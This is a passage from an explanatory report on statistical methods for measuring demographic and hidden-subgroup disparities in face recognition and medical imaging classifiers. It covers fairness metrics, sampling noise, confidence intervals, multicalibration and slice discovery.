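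The geometric mean solves only part of the problem. If any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio cannot be calculated. NIST also wanted to avoid giving a bad score to an algorithm whose error rate is near zero in one group and low but higher in another, when a competitor is less accurate for both. Systems X and Y are such a case, and the geometric mean still gives X the better score.

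In the 2022 results, the highest FNMR was almost always between one and two times the geometric mean. For false matches, the ratio ranged from about 6 to over 300. A developer could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which error it advertised. Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women between the black and white test groups. Biometric Update reports that the algorithm scored 1.01 for false non-matches, which is almost parity, and 20.63 for false matches, so at least one group's FMR was about twenty times the geometric mean. Both results can be correct, because the announcement covered only black and white people.

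The values in the Gini column depend on which formula is used. NIST's web page describes the coefficient as the mean absolute difference across all groups divided by the mean. The standard formula also divides by two, as do Solano and colleagues when they restate NIST's measure. For system X, the web page's formula gives 0.57, the standard formula gives 0.29, and Howard and colleagues' corrected version gives 0.43. The choice doesn't affect rankings within one table, because it multiplies every score by the same number, but it can make two studies appear to disagree. A published value above 1 would show that someone had left out the factor of two.

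### What the international standard and EU law require

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is the international standard for measuring how biometric performance varies between demographic groups. Howard is one of its editors, according to Biometric Update's *Practical problems in biometric fairness coming ISO standard explored in EAB webinar*. The standard calls for differences and ratios between the groups' FMRs and FNMRs but does not prescribe a single score, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains. Two laboratories can therefore follow it and summarise the same results differently.

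The standard does recommend applying one threshold to all groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this recommendation and reports a Gini coefficient. For comparison with earlier work, it also reports the average and standard deviation of the groups' accuracy when each group has its own best threshold. It strongly discourages further use of these older measures because separate thresholds can make an unfair system look fair, as explained in the first section.

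The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not name a score either. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also describe performance for these groups "when appropriate". The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for biometric systems until December 2027 at the latest.

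The high-risk category includes software that identifies people remotely, such as by searching a database for a face from a security camera. It excludes software that only verifies a claimed identity, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller with their passport. But the scores in this section were mostly designed for and tested on verification, and they don't account for who is in the database. A provider of search software would do better to report each group's false positive identification rate and the make-up of the database.

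### Measures that do not depend on one threshold

Every fairness measure so far describes a system at one threshold, and we saw with the synthetic system how much results can change with the threshold. Kotwal and Marcel's Distribution Fairness Index instead compares the groups' whole distributions of similarity scores. It averages the distributions and measures how far each group's distribution is from that average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

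Solano and colleagues, at the Autonomous University of Madrid and the company Veridas, found a weakness in Kotwal and Marcel's index. Accurate systems make errors only in the tails of the score distributions, where a few genuine pairs get low scores and a few impostor pairs get high ones. The tails contain so few comparisons that they hardly affect an index calculated from the whole distribution. The index also mixes genuine and impostor scores.

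The Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI) treats genuine and impostor scores separately and splits each distribution into a tail and a centre. For group i, with divergences Tᵢ in the tail and Cᵢ in the centre, the departure from the average is

Sᵢ = w_t Tᵢ + w_c Cᵢ

where w_t and w_c are weights the analyst chooses. For K groups, the index is

CEI = 1 − (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / (K log₂ K)

A value of 1 means all groups have the same distribution. A second version uses only the group that differs most from the average.

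Solano and colleagues tested the measures on artificial scores with a known bias. When they raised the number of impostor pairs with high scores, the Gini of the FMRs was 0.30, but the Distribution Fairness Index stayed at 0.997, close to perfect. When they shifted the centres of the distributions and left the tails similar, the index fell to 0.84, but the Gini was only 0.04. The CEI detected both changes, with values for impostor scores of 0.62 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

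Those values come from defining the tail as the outermost 5% of scores and giving it a weight of 0.8. In a third test, with a bias in the tail of the genuine scores, the CEI was 0.57 with these settings but 0.99, which would indicate an almost perfectly fair system, when the tail was the outermost quarter and had a weight of 0.2. The CEI therefore removes the need to choose a threshold, but analysts must instead choose the tail's size and weight, which are harder to relate to how anyone will use the system.

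The CEI also disagreed with the older measures on real photographs. Solano and colleagues tested a ResNet-100 network on three sets of real faces and one synthetic set. For false matches, the network's results on Racial Faces in the Wild were the fairest of the four by the Gini (0.29) and by the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean (1.9), but the least fair by the CEI (0.64). Measures of error rates can also disagree with each other. On the MORph set, a commercial algorithm had a much lower Gini of false match rates than ResNet-100 (0.24 against 0.38), but the ratio to the geometric mean was 2.94 for both.

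The CEI measures how much the groups' distributions differ. A group that the system recognises unusually well lowers it just as a badly served group does, so a low CEI does not show that anyone is worse off. A shift in the centre of a distribution may cause no errors at the current threshold, though it can help an operator anticipate what might happen at another. Solano and colleagues therefore recommend using the CEI together with group error rates.

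### Can tests show which measure is best?

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposed a Fairness Disagreement Index that averages how differently two measures score and rank the same groups, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one face recognition model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another, which Alsayed considered substantial disagreement. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by demographics.

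The paper's example suggests that much of this disagreement may be an artefact. In a table of four groups, accuracy falls from the first group to the last while both error rates rise, so all three measures rank the groups in the same order. But the published formula does not reverse either scale to account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. Applied to this table, it gives an index of 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers lowers the index to 0.02. The table also lists an impossible combination of figures for the first group: 90% accuracy, a 5% false positive rate and a 3% false negative rate. With those error rates, accuracy must be at least 95%.

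Fime, a company that tests and advises on payment and identity technology, has a separate study with a similar title. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* announces a comparison of 19 fairness metrics under varied real-world conditions and a framework for choosing between them. It concludes mainly that the right metric depends on the type of bias. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) presented the research in October 2026 as evidence that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

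That conclusion fits the results above, but it is awkward for certification, where a laboratory has to pass or fail a product. A rule that no group's error rate may exceed five times another's would pass system X and fail system Y. A rule that no two groups' error rates may differ by more than one percentage point would fail X and pass Y. If the laboratory lets developers choose the rule after seeing their results, both systems will pass. If it instead fixes in advance a maximum error rate that applies to every group, it will at least never fail Y while passing X.

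## How much of a measured gap is sampling noise?

A laboratory that sets a maximum error rate for every group can still fail a system that meets the standard, because it measures each rate on a limited number of trials. If a group's true error rate is e and the test includes n independent trials of that group, the measured rate typically differs from e by about one standard error:

standard error = √(e(1 − e) / n)

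If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 trials and 2.2 points with 100. Splitting a test set into ten equal groups therefore makes the standard error for each group about three times as large as for the whole set. Chance also usually pushes the groups' measured rates further apart, so a measure of how much groups differ will be too high on average, even though the chance errors in any single group's rate average out to zero over many tests.

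### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose ten groups all have a true error rate of 5% and a tester runs 100 trials on each. If F(k) is the probability that one group has at most k errors, the expected number of errors in the worst group is the sum of 1 − F(k)¹⁰ over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This sum is about 8.6, so the worst group's measured error rate averages about 8.6%. The best group's averages 2.0%. The expected gap between them is therefore about 6.6 points, all of it due to sampling noise.

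Dividing the same trials more finely makes the illusion worse.

| 1,000 trials, true error 5% in every group | Standard error of each rate | Expected highest rate | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 500 | 1.0 points | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| 10 groups of 100 | 2.2 points | 8.6% | 6.6 points |
| 50 groups of 20 | 4.9 points | 18.4% | 18.4 points |

With 1,000 trials in each of the ten groups, the expected highest rate would fall to 6.1%.

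The bias also shrinks when one group really is much worse than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which group comes last. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studied the equivalent problem in randomised experiments, where researchers overestimate the option that performed best. The overestimate was largest with small samples and near-ties. Some corrections overshot in those cases, and when there was a clear winner, the uncorrected figure was often the most accurate. For worst-group error, a tester can pick the worst group using half the data and measure its error on the other half. In the example of ten equal groups, this gives 5% on average. But the tester may pick the wrong group, which would make the result understate the true worst-group error.

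### A Gini of 0.83 among equal users

The problem is more severe for individual users, who usually have fewer trials than groups. Suppose every user has a true error rate of 1% and makes 20 attempts. About 82% of users will have no errors, 98.3% at most one and 99.9% at most two. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, give a formula for the Gini coefficient of such counts, in which F(k) is the share of users with at most k errors and μ is the mean number of errors:

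Gini = Σₖ F(k)[1 − F(k)] / μ

Here μ is 0.2, so the Gini is (0.818 × 0.182 + 0.983 × 0.017 + 0.999 × 0.001) / 0.2 = 0.83. This value is due entirely to chance, because all users have the same true error rate and the Gini of their true rates is zero. With 200 attempts per user, the Gini would be 0.38, and with 2,000 it would be 0.13. The high values that Eberz found in accurate biometric systems are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many trials were used to estimate each user's error rate.

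The n/(n − 1) correction adjusts for having few users, so it does not solve this problem, which comes from having few trials per user. Vila and Saulo show that the corrected Gini is still biased when the counts follow a Poisson or geometric distribution, and they propose a further adjustment that reduced the bias in simulations with 25 to 100 users. But their adjustment still estimates the Gini of the error counts, which in this example is 0.83 regardless of the number of users.

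### Intervals for small counts

A system that makes no errors in 100 trials may still have a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, it would have a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 trials without an error. In general, after n trials with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is roughly 3/n.

The textbook 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails here. It puts the measured rate of zero into the formula for the standard error and gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 of its own standard errors. With a measured rate p and z = 1.96, its limits are

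[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a group with no errors in 100 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 5%, the group with the most errors will typically have about nine in 100. Its interval runs from 4.8% to 16.2%, which includes the true rate.

### Count people, not trials

These intervals assume independent trials, but one person's trials tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100 error-free trials came from ten people, and the system either always or never fails a given person. The test then contains only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of people the system fails is 26%.

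Treating correlated trials as independent can change a study's conclusions. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 speech clips from only 105 speakers in the transcription study by Koenecke and colleagues (*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, 2024). When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they first averaged each speaker's clips, race and gender still mattered, but the evidence for this combined effect disappeared.

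A standard remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw people at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include all of each person's trials, and include them twice if the person was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the error rate.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

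For the FMR, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance when a test compares all pairs of G people:

variance = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

V is the variance of a single pair's rate, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. As G grows, the first term shrinks as 1/G², but the second shrinks only as 1/G. The second term therefore dominates in a large test, and an analyst who ignores it will report an interval that is far too narrow.

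Fogliato and colleagues compared six methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated data with 50 people and five images of each, or about 31,000 comparisons between different people. A popular bootstrap that resamples people but keeps each person's comparisons with everyone else gave intervals that were too narrow for the false match rate (FMR). Versions that resample both members of each pair worked well when errors were common. When errors are rare, every bootstrap can fail, because a sample without errors produces only resamples without errors. The most reliable method was a Wilson interval in which n is the number of independent trials that would give the same variance. Even this interval was sometimes too narrow on real police photographs, perhaps because pictures taken on the same day share a camera and lighting.

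### Many groups, many chances of a false alarm

If a tester makes ten independent comparisons of groups with a benchmark, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies this correction when comparing each group of patients with all the others, and reports Wilson intervals for accuracy and for both kinds of error.

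*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) uses the bootstrap instead. In each resample, it records the largest change in any group's false negative rate, then uses these values to set a single margin of error for all groups. A product counts as inequitable if any group's rate differs from the overall rate by more than that margin. This corrects for the number of groups, but the margin is largely determined by the smallest groups because their rates are the noisiest, so the test can miss a real gap in a large group.

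### Correcting the measure itself

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of disparity, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the generalised entropy index. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, all six measures were too high on average, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands when the true disparities are the same. The developer might then reduce the model's accuracy for everyone to close a gap that does not exist.

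For the variance between groups, the bias has an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

An analyst can therefore estimate the last term from the data and subtract it, a correction that dates from 1954. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy of 80%. Chance alone would give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. After the correction, the estimated variance was centred on zero.

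The bootstrap reintroduces the bias because it resamples from measured rates that already contain noise and then adds about the same amount of noise again. The analyst must therefore subtract nearly twice as much noise. The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance when the groups were of equal size.

| | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
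| All groups equally accurate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True accuracy from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

Lum and colleagues then tested an income classifier on the Adult data. Without a correction, the intervals indicated that the share of high earners it correctly identified varied by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals included zero. Only 0.1% of the roughly 14,650 people in the test set were in the oldest age group, and this measure counts only the high earners among them.

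### Do users differ by more than chance?

For individual users, the corresponding question is whether their error counts vary more than a binomial distribution allows. The beta-binomial model lets each user's true error rate vary around a mean m. With n trials per user, the variance of the error counts is

nm(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same user. It is 0 if everyone has the same true error rate and 1 if the system always fails some users and never fails the rest. To test whether ρ is above zero, an analyst can simulate many data sets in which everyone has the average error rate, and count how often the simulated users' error rates vary at least as much as those of the real users.

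The table compares two populations of 1,000 users who make 20 attempts each. In both, the average error rate is 1%.

| | Everyone has a 1% error rate | One user in 20 has a 20% rate, the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no errors | 818 | 951 |
| Users with two or more errors | 17 | 47 |
| Variance relative to the binomial | 1 | 4.6 |
| Gini of true rates | 0 | 0.95 |
| Gini of measured rates | 0.83 | 0.96 |

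The measured Gini is high in both cases, but the variance clearly differs. The test needs at least two trials per user, preferably on different days. If all of a person's trials come from one session, a badly placed camera can make it look as if the system always fails for that person.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race, age and sex, quickly become too small to measure separately. In one sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that Herlihy and colleagues describe, eight of 32 such groups had fewer than ten members, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Analysts often drop these groups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide the people most at risk.

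The alternative is to use data from other groups. One version, empirical Bayes, pulls each measured rate towards the overall mean:

estimate = mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (measured rate − mean)

Here τ² is the estimated variance of the true rates across groups, and s is the group's standard error. A large group has a small s, so its estimate stays close to its measured rate, while a tiny group's estimate moves most of the way to the mean.

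Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, modelled a classifier's scores from each person's group and other characteristics, so that the estimate for older Hispanic women could also draw on data from other older people and other Hispanic women. They tested this on samples from much larger data sets, which let them compare the estimates with the correct values. The estimates were generally more accurate than raw group rates, especially for small groups. But when the classifier's behaviour depended on combinations of characteristics, a model that left out those combinations was less accurate than the raw rates. They recommend checking the model's predictions on held-out data and using the raw rates if the predictions are poor.

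Herlihy and colleagues used a regression that can give every group its own adjustment but penalises large adjustments. On the diabetes data, the regression was about as accurate as empirical Bayes and a related method called James–Stein, and all three were much more accurate than the raw rates or Miller and colleagues' approach. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Miller and colleagues' intervals were even narrower but missed the true value too often.

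Shrinking estimates towards the mean can hide a real failure in a small group that is very different from the rest. Suppose the mean error rate is 5%, the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of two points, and the system fails 8 of 20 trials in one group. Empirical Bayes, with a standard error based on the 5% mean, shrinks the measured 40% to an estimate of 10%. If the true rate were 10%, eight or more failures would occur only about four times in 10,000. The group's Wilson interval, 22% to 61%, also excludes 10%. The estimate shrinks this far because the other groups' rates lie close together, which makes such an extreme rate almost impossible under the formula's assumptions.

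A model that only adds separate effects has the same weakness. In the police test at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was close to zero for white men, 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for black men. Adding the effects of sex and ethnicity would predict a rate of about 0.5% for black women, but the measured rate was 9.9%. Analysts should therefore publish the raw counts next to any adjusted estimates and investigate groups where the two are hard to reconcile.

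### When a group is too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result could reveal a disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this size limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* for differences in how often a classifier gives a favourable decision. If the classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the data can show that the group is at a disadvantage. Their method uses a standard test for large groups and switches to Bayesian intervals when any relevant count is below 30.

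The chance of detecting a gap rises steeply with group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes, and the gap reached significance in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when its gap does not reach significance, and looking for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which features it uses. Detection also depends on the choice of test. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), the fluctuation test often detected moderate differences between groups that a permutation test almost never found.

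Software such as *meval* (2025) now calculates intervals for every group and lets users set a minimum group size. A minimum keeps the noisiest rates out of the results, but an analyst who uses one should list the groups it removed, because readers may otherwise assume that those groups had no problems.

### How many trials does a test need?

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that testers can use before collecting data. For two equally large groups with error rates e₁ and e₂, it becomes

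trials per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] / (e₁ − e₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A tester needs about 2,300 independent trials per group to detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons raises this to about 3,900.

For false match rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, the formula gives about 2.4 million comparisons per group. The rates are 1,000 times lower, so the test needs about 1,000 times as many trials. In both cases, a doubling is detectable because the group with the lower rate produces about 23 errors.

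About 2,200 people can form 2.4 million pairs, but many of those pairs share a person and so are not independent. Getting that many independent pairs would take nearly five million people per group. In practice, testers accept some overlap and widen their intervals to allow for it. When testers cannot run every comparison, Fogliato and colleagues advise choosing pairs that share as few people as possible.

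### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

If a tester runs 300 trials on each of two groups whose true error rates are 1% and 2%, the chance of a significant result is less than one in five. The tester will probably report no significant difference even though one group has twice the error rate. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates among the diabetes patients, but they called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equality because the intervals were so wide. The same caution applies to official statements that face search software shows no significant demographic variation.

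To show that two groups are treated nearly equally, a tester needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. At a 5% significance level, the system passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. A small test produces a wide interval, so the system fails for lack of evidence. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that this is the right standard for a regulator because the company must show that it complies.

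Showing that two groups have equivalent error rates can take more data than finding a difference. If both groups have a true error rate of 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, an equivalence test needs about 6,800 trials per group for an 80% chance of passing. In very large tests, even differences well within the margin can be statistically significant. With a million trials per group, measured rates of 1.00% and 1.05% differ significantly, yet they would easily pass an equivalence test with that margin.

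The margin has to depend on how large the error rates are. A margin of half a percentage point would be useless for false matches, because a system with rates of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another would pass. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* sets two limits on price differences, one proportional and one in dollars, and a company must meet both. A similar pair of limits for error rates would catch the hundredfold gap in false matches.

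## What if nobody has labelled the group that fails?

Testers can calculate intervals and sample sizes only for groups they can identify in their data. Medical datasets often record a patient's age and sex but not the features that make an image easy or hard to classify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem. In hidden stratification, one label, such as "lung cancer", covers several visually distinct kinds of case, and a classifier can fail on one of them while its average accuracy stays high.

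### Recognising a disease by its treatment

The paper's best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, labels both treated and untreated cases as pneumothorax. In the test set, 80% of these cases had a drain, so a classifier could do well by detecting drains.

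A radiologist noticed the problem while looking through the errors of a copy of CheXNet, a well-known classifier trained on this collection. Many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the classifier did worst on the patients who most needed it.

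Those three figures are slightly inconsistent. If both kinds of case were compared with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. But later tests leave little doubt that the gap is real. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that its classifiers did worse on two X-ray collections when images with drains were left out, and *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original result using drain labels from a second classifier.

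The harshest test is in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022), which ran CheXNet on about 6,250 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. In a deliberately unfavourable comparison, CheXNet had to distinguish patients with untreated pneumothorax from patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, which is close to guessing. When the patients with pneumothorax had tubes and the others did not, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. On emergency X-rays with no tubes, CheXNet had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the combined readings of trainee radiologists and 0.84 for those of trainees in other specialties.

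Developers can do a lot about a misleading cue once someone has identified it. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on images in which experts had outlined the collapsed area. An earlier version, with outlines for only about half of its positive cases, had an AUC of 0.77 for cases with a tube and 0.60 for cases without one. The newer version raised these to 0.89 and 0.83. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the newer version also trained on images from more hospitals, including the one that supplied the test images.

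In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician described the problem in plain language to a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small public dataset and used its output to balance the training data. The AUC on drain-free images rose in every collection tested, for example from 0.70 to 0.90 on X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya. At its default threshold, the final model detected 68% of cases without a drain and 55% of cases with one, so it now does better on the more urgent cases. The clinician had to suspect the problem before the agent could work on it.

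Drains are only one cause of hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98% of fractures overall, but only 90% of the subtle ones and 91% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, which were relatively rare. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (2023), Tang, Seah and colleagues examined a commercial X-ray program made by their own company. Its performance was mostly consistent across types of tube and catheter, but it was worst at judging the position of a thin catheter inserted through the arm.

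Demographic labels would not have revealed any of these failures. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that missed abnormalities in breast X-rays were associated with distorted breast tissue but not significantly with race. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correlate with the patient information developers have.

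### When each attribute looks fair and the combination does not

An evaluation can also miss a group even when the data records every attribute needed to define it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the paper's example, a population is divided equally between black and white people and between men and women, and a classifier labels all black men and white women positive and everyone else negative. If the correct labels are unrelated to race and gender, the false positive rates are as follows.

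| False positive rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checked race and gender separately would find no difference. Checking every combination solves the problem for two attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups defined by four of them and over a million defined by all 20.

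Kearns and colleagues therefore ask for fairness across a whole class of groups, such as every group that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define. For each group g, they multiply its share of the people who should get a "no" by the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if no group exceeds a limit γ:

(share of true negatives in g) × |FPR of g − overall FPR| ≤ γ

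For black men in the table, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size keeps the test feasible because an auditor doesn't need a precise error rate for each tiny group. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the complexity of the rules that define the groups, not with the number of groups. But the weighting also gives small groups weak protection. A group with 1% of the true negatives and a false positive rate 50 percentage points above average has a product of 0.005, the same as a group with half of the true negatives and a gap of one point. Any group whose share is below γ passes regardless of its error rate.

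An auditor can search for violations without listing every group by training a second program on the people who should have got a "no". The program tries to predict, from protected attributes alone, which of them the classifier wrongly accepted. If it does better than always guessing the more common outcome, the people it picks out, or everyone else, have an unusual false positive rate.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search for a badly treated group is as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that beats guessing when there may be no perfect rule. No efficient method is likely to succeed on every dataset, even for simple rules. But ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice, and the researchers used fast regressions to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. An auditor can directly verify any badly treated group that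 the search finds, but such a group may exist even if the search finds none.

### What multicalibration guarantees

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores that represent probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who get a score of 0.3 turn out to have the condition. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this to hold approximately within every sufficiently large group in a chosen class. For each group S and each score v,

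|average outcome of the members of S who score v − v| ≤ α

apart from a small allowance for scores that few members receive. Their example is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The score is calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to members who would reliably repay. If the class includes a rule that picks those people out, multicalibration forces the lender to score them accurately. The groups can overlap and need not involve race or gender.

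The guarantee does not cover error rates. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50% chance of repaying, while in group B half the people have a 2% chance and the other half 98%. If a lender knows only each person's chance and uses it as their score, the scores are perfectly multicalibrated. But yes-or-no decisions based on them will be wrong half the time in group A and at best 2% of the time in group B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this, since they don't regard unequal error rates as proof of discrimination when outcomes are uncertain. People in group A are still more likely to get a wrong decision, so error rates still need measuring even when scores are multicalibrated.

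Multicalibration does not have to reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to make any existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its average squared distance from the true probabilities. But finding a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as agnostic learning, the same problem that makes auditing difficult.

Multicalibration also takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data, rather than 100 times. The cubic rate applies when the list of groups gets longer as the allowed error gets smaller. For a small fixed list, the number of examples grows only as 1/ε².

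Regulators have to check predictors that other people built, which can be harder than building a good one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proved that for some classes of groups, a developer can efficiently train a multicalibrated predictor. For the same classes, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the multicalibration error of a given predictor. Regulators can instead check a stricter property called swap multicalibration, which can be done efficiently with the same training routine but generally needs more data.

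Meta uses multicalibration on a large scale. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method in which engineers list features, such as a user's age and country, instead of groups. It works in rounds:

1. Train a set of small decision trees to correct the model's scores, using the listed features and the current score as inputs.
2. Apply the corrections, which may upset the calibration of some other group.
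3. Repeat with the corrected scores, and stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

In live comparisons, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple correction applied to all scores, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it improved average loss for 89% and overall calibration for 86%. The method therefore rarely harms average performance, but these averages don't measure how much the worst-served groups gained. The gain is also likely to vary, since *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that some ordinary models already had little multicalibration error to remove. No method of this kind can protect a group that the listed features don't describe, such as untreated patients when nobody records chest drains.

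### Finding groups by clustering the data

Slice discovery looks for failing groups in the examples themselves. A slice is a coherent set of examples on which a model does badly. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, is an influential method for images and has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network pretrained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
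2. **Cluster.** A statistical model groups images that have similar embeddings and on which the classifier behaves similarly. A weight sets how much the classifier's behaviour counts relative to the image's appearance.
3. **Describe.** CLIP also embeds text, so the software can search for phrases whose embeddings lie close to a cluster's.

Even crude clustering can sometimes find a failing group that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a standard clustering algorithm to their classifiers' internal features to see whether it would recover three groups they already knew about. For pneumothorax, 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably notice the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters differed little in their shares of images with joint disease (12% and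 8%) or metal implants (29% and 26%).

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a version of Domino that does not need the correct answers. They first planted a failure by adding a fake hospital tag to chest X-rays, more often to those showing disease. The method was not given a record of which X-rays had the tag, but its purest clusters had about the same accuracy as the true groups with and without the tag. On unaltered X-rays, it repeatedly found clusters with less than 60% accuracy, while most clusters had around 90%. Dividing the patients by 20 recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy as low.

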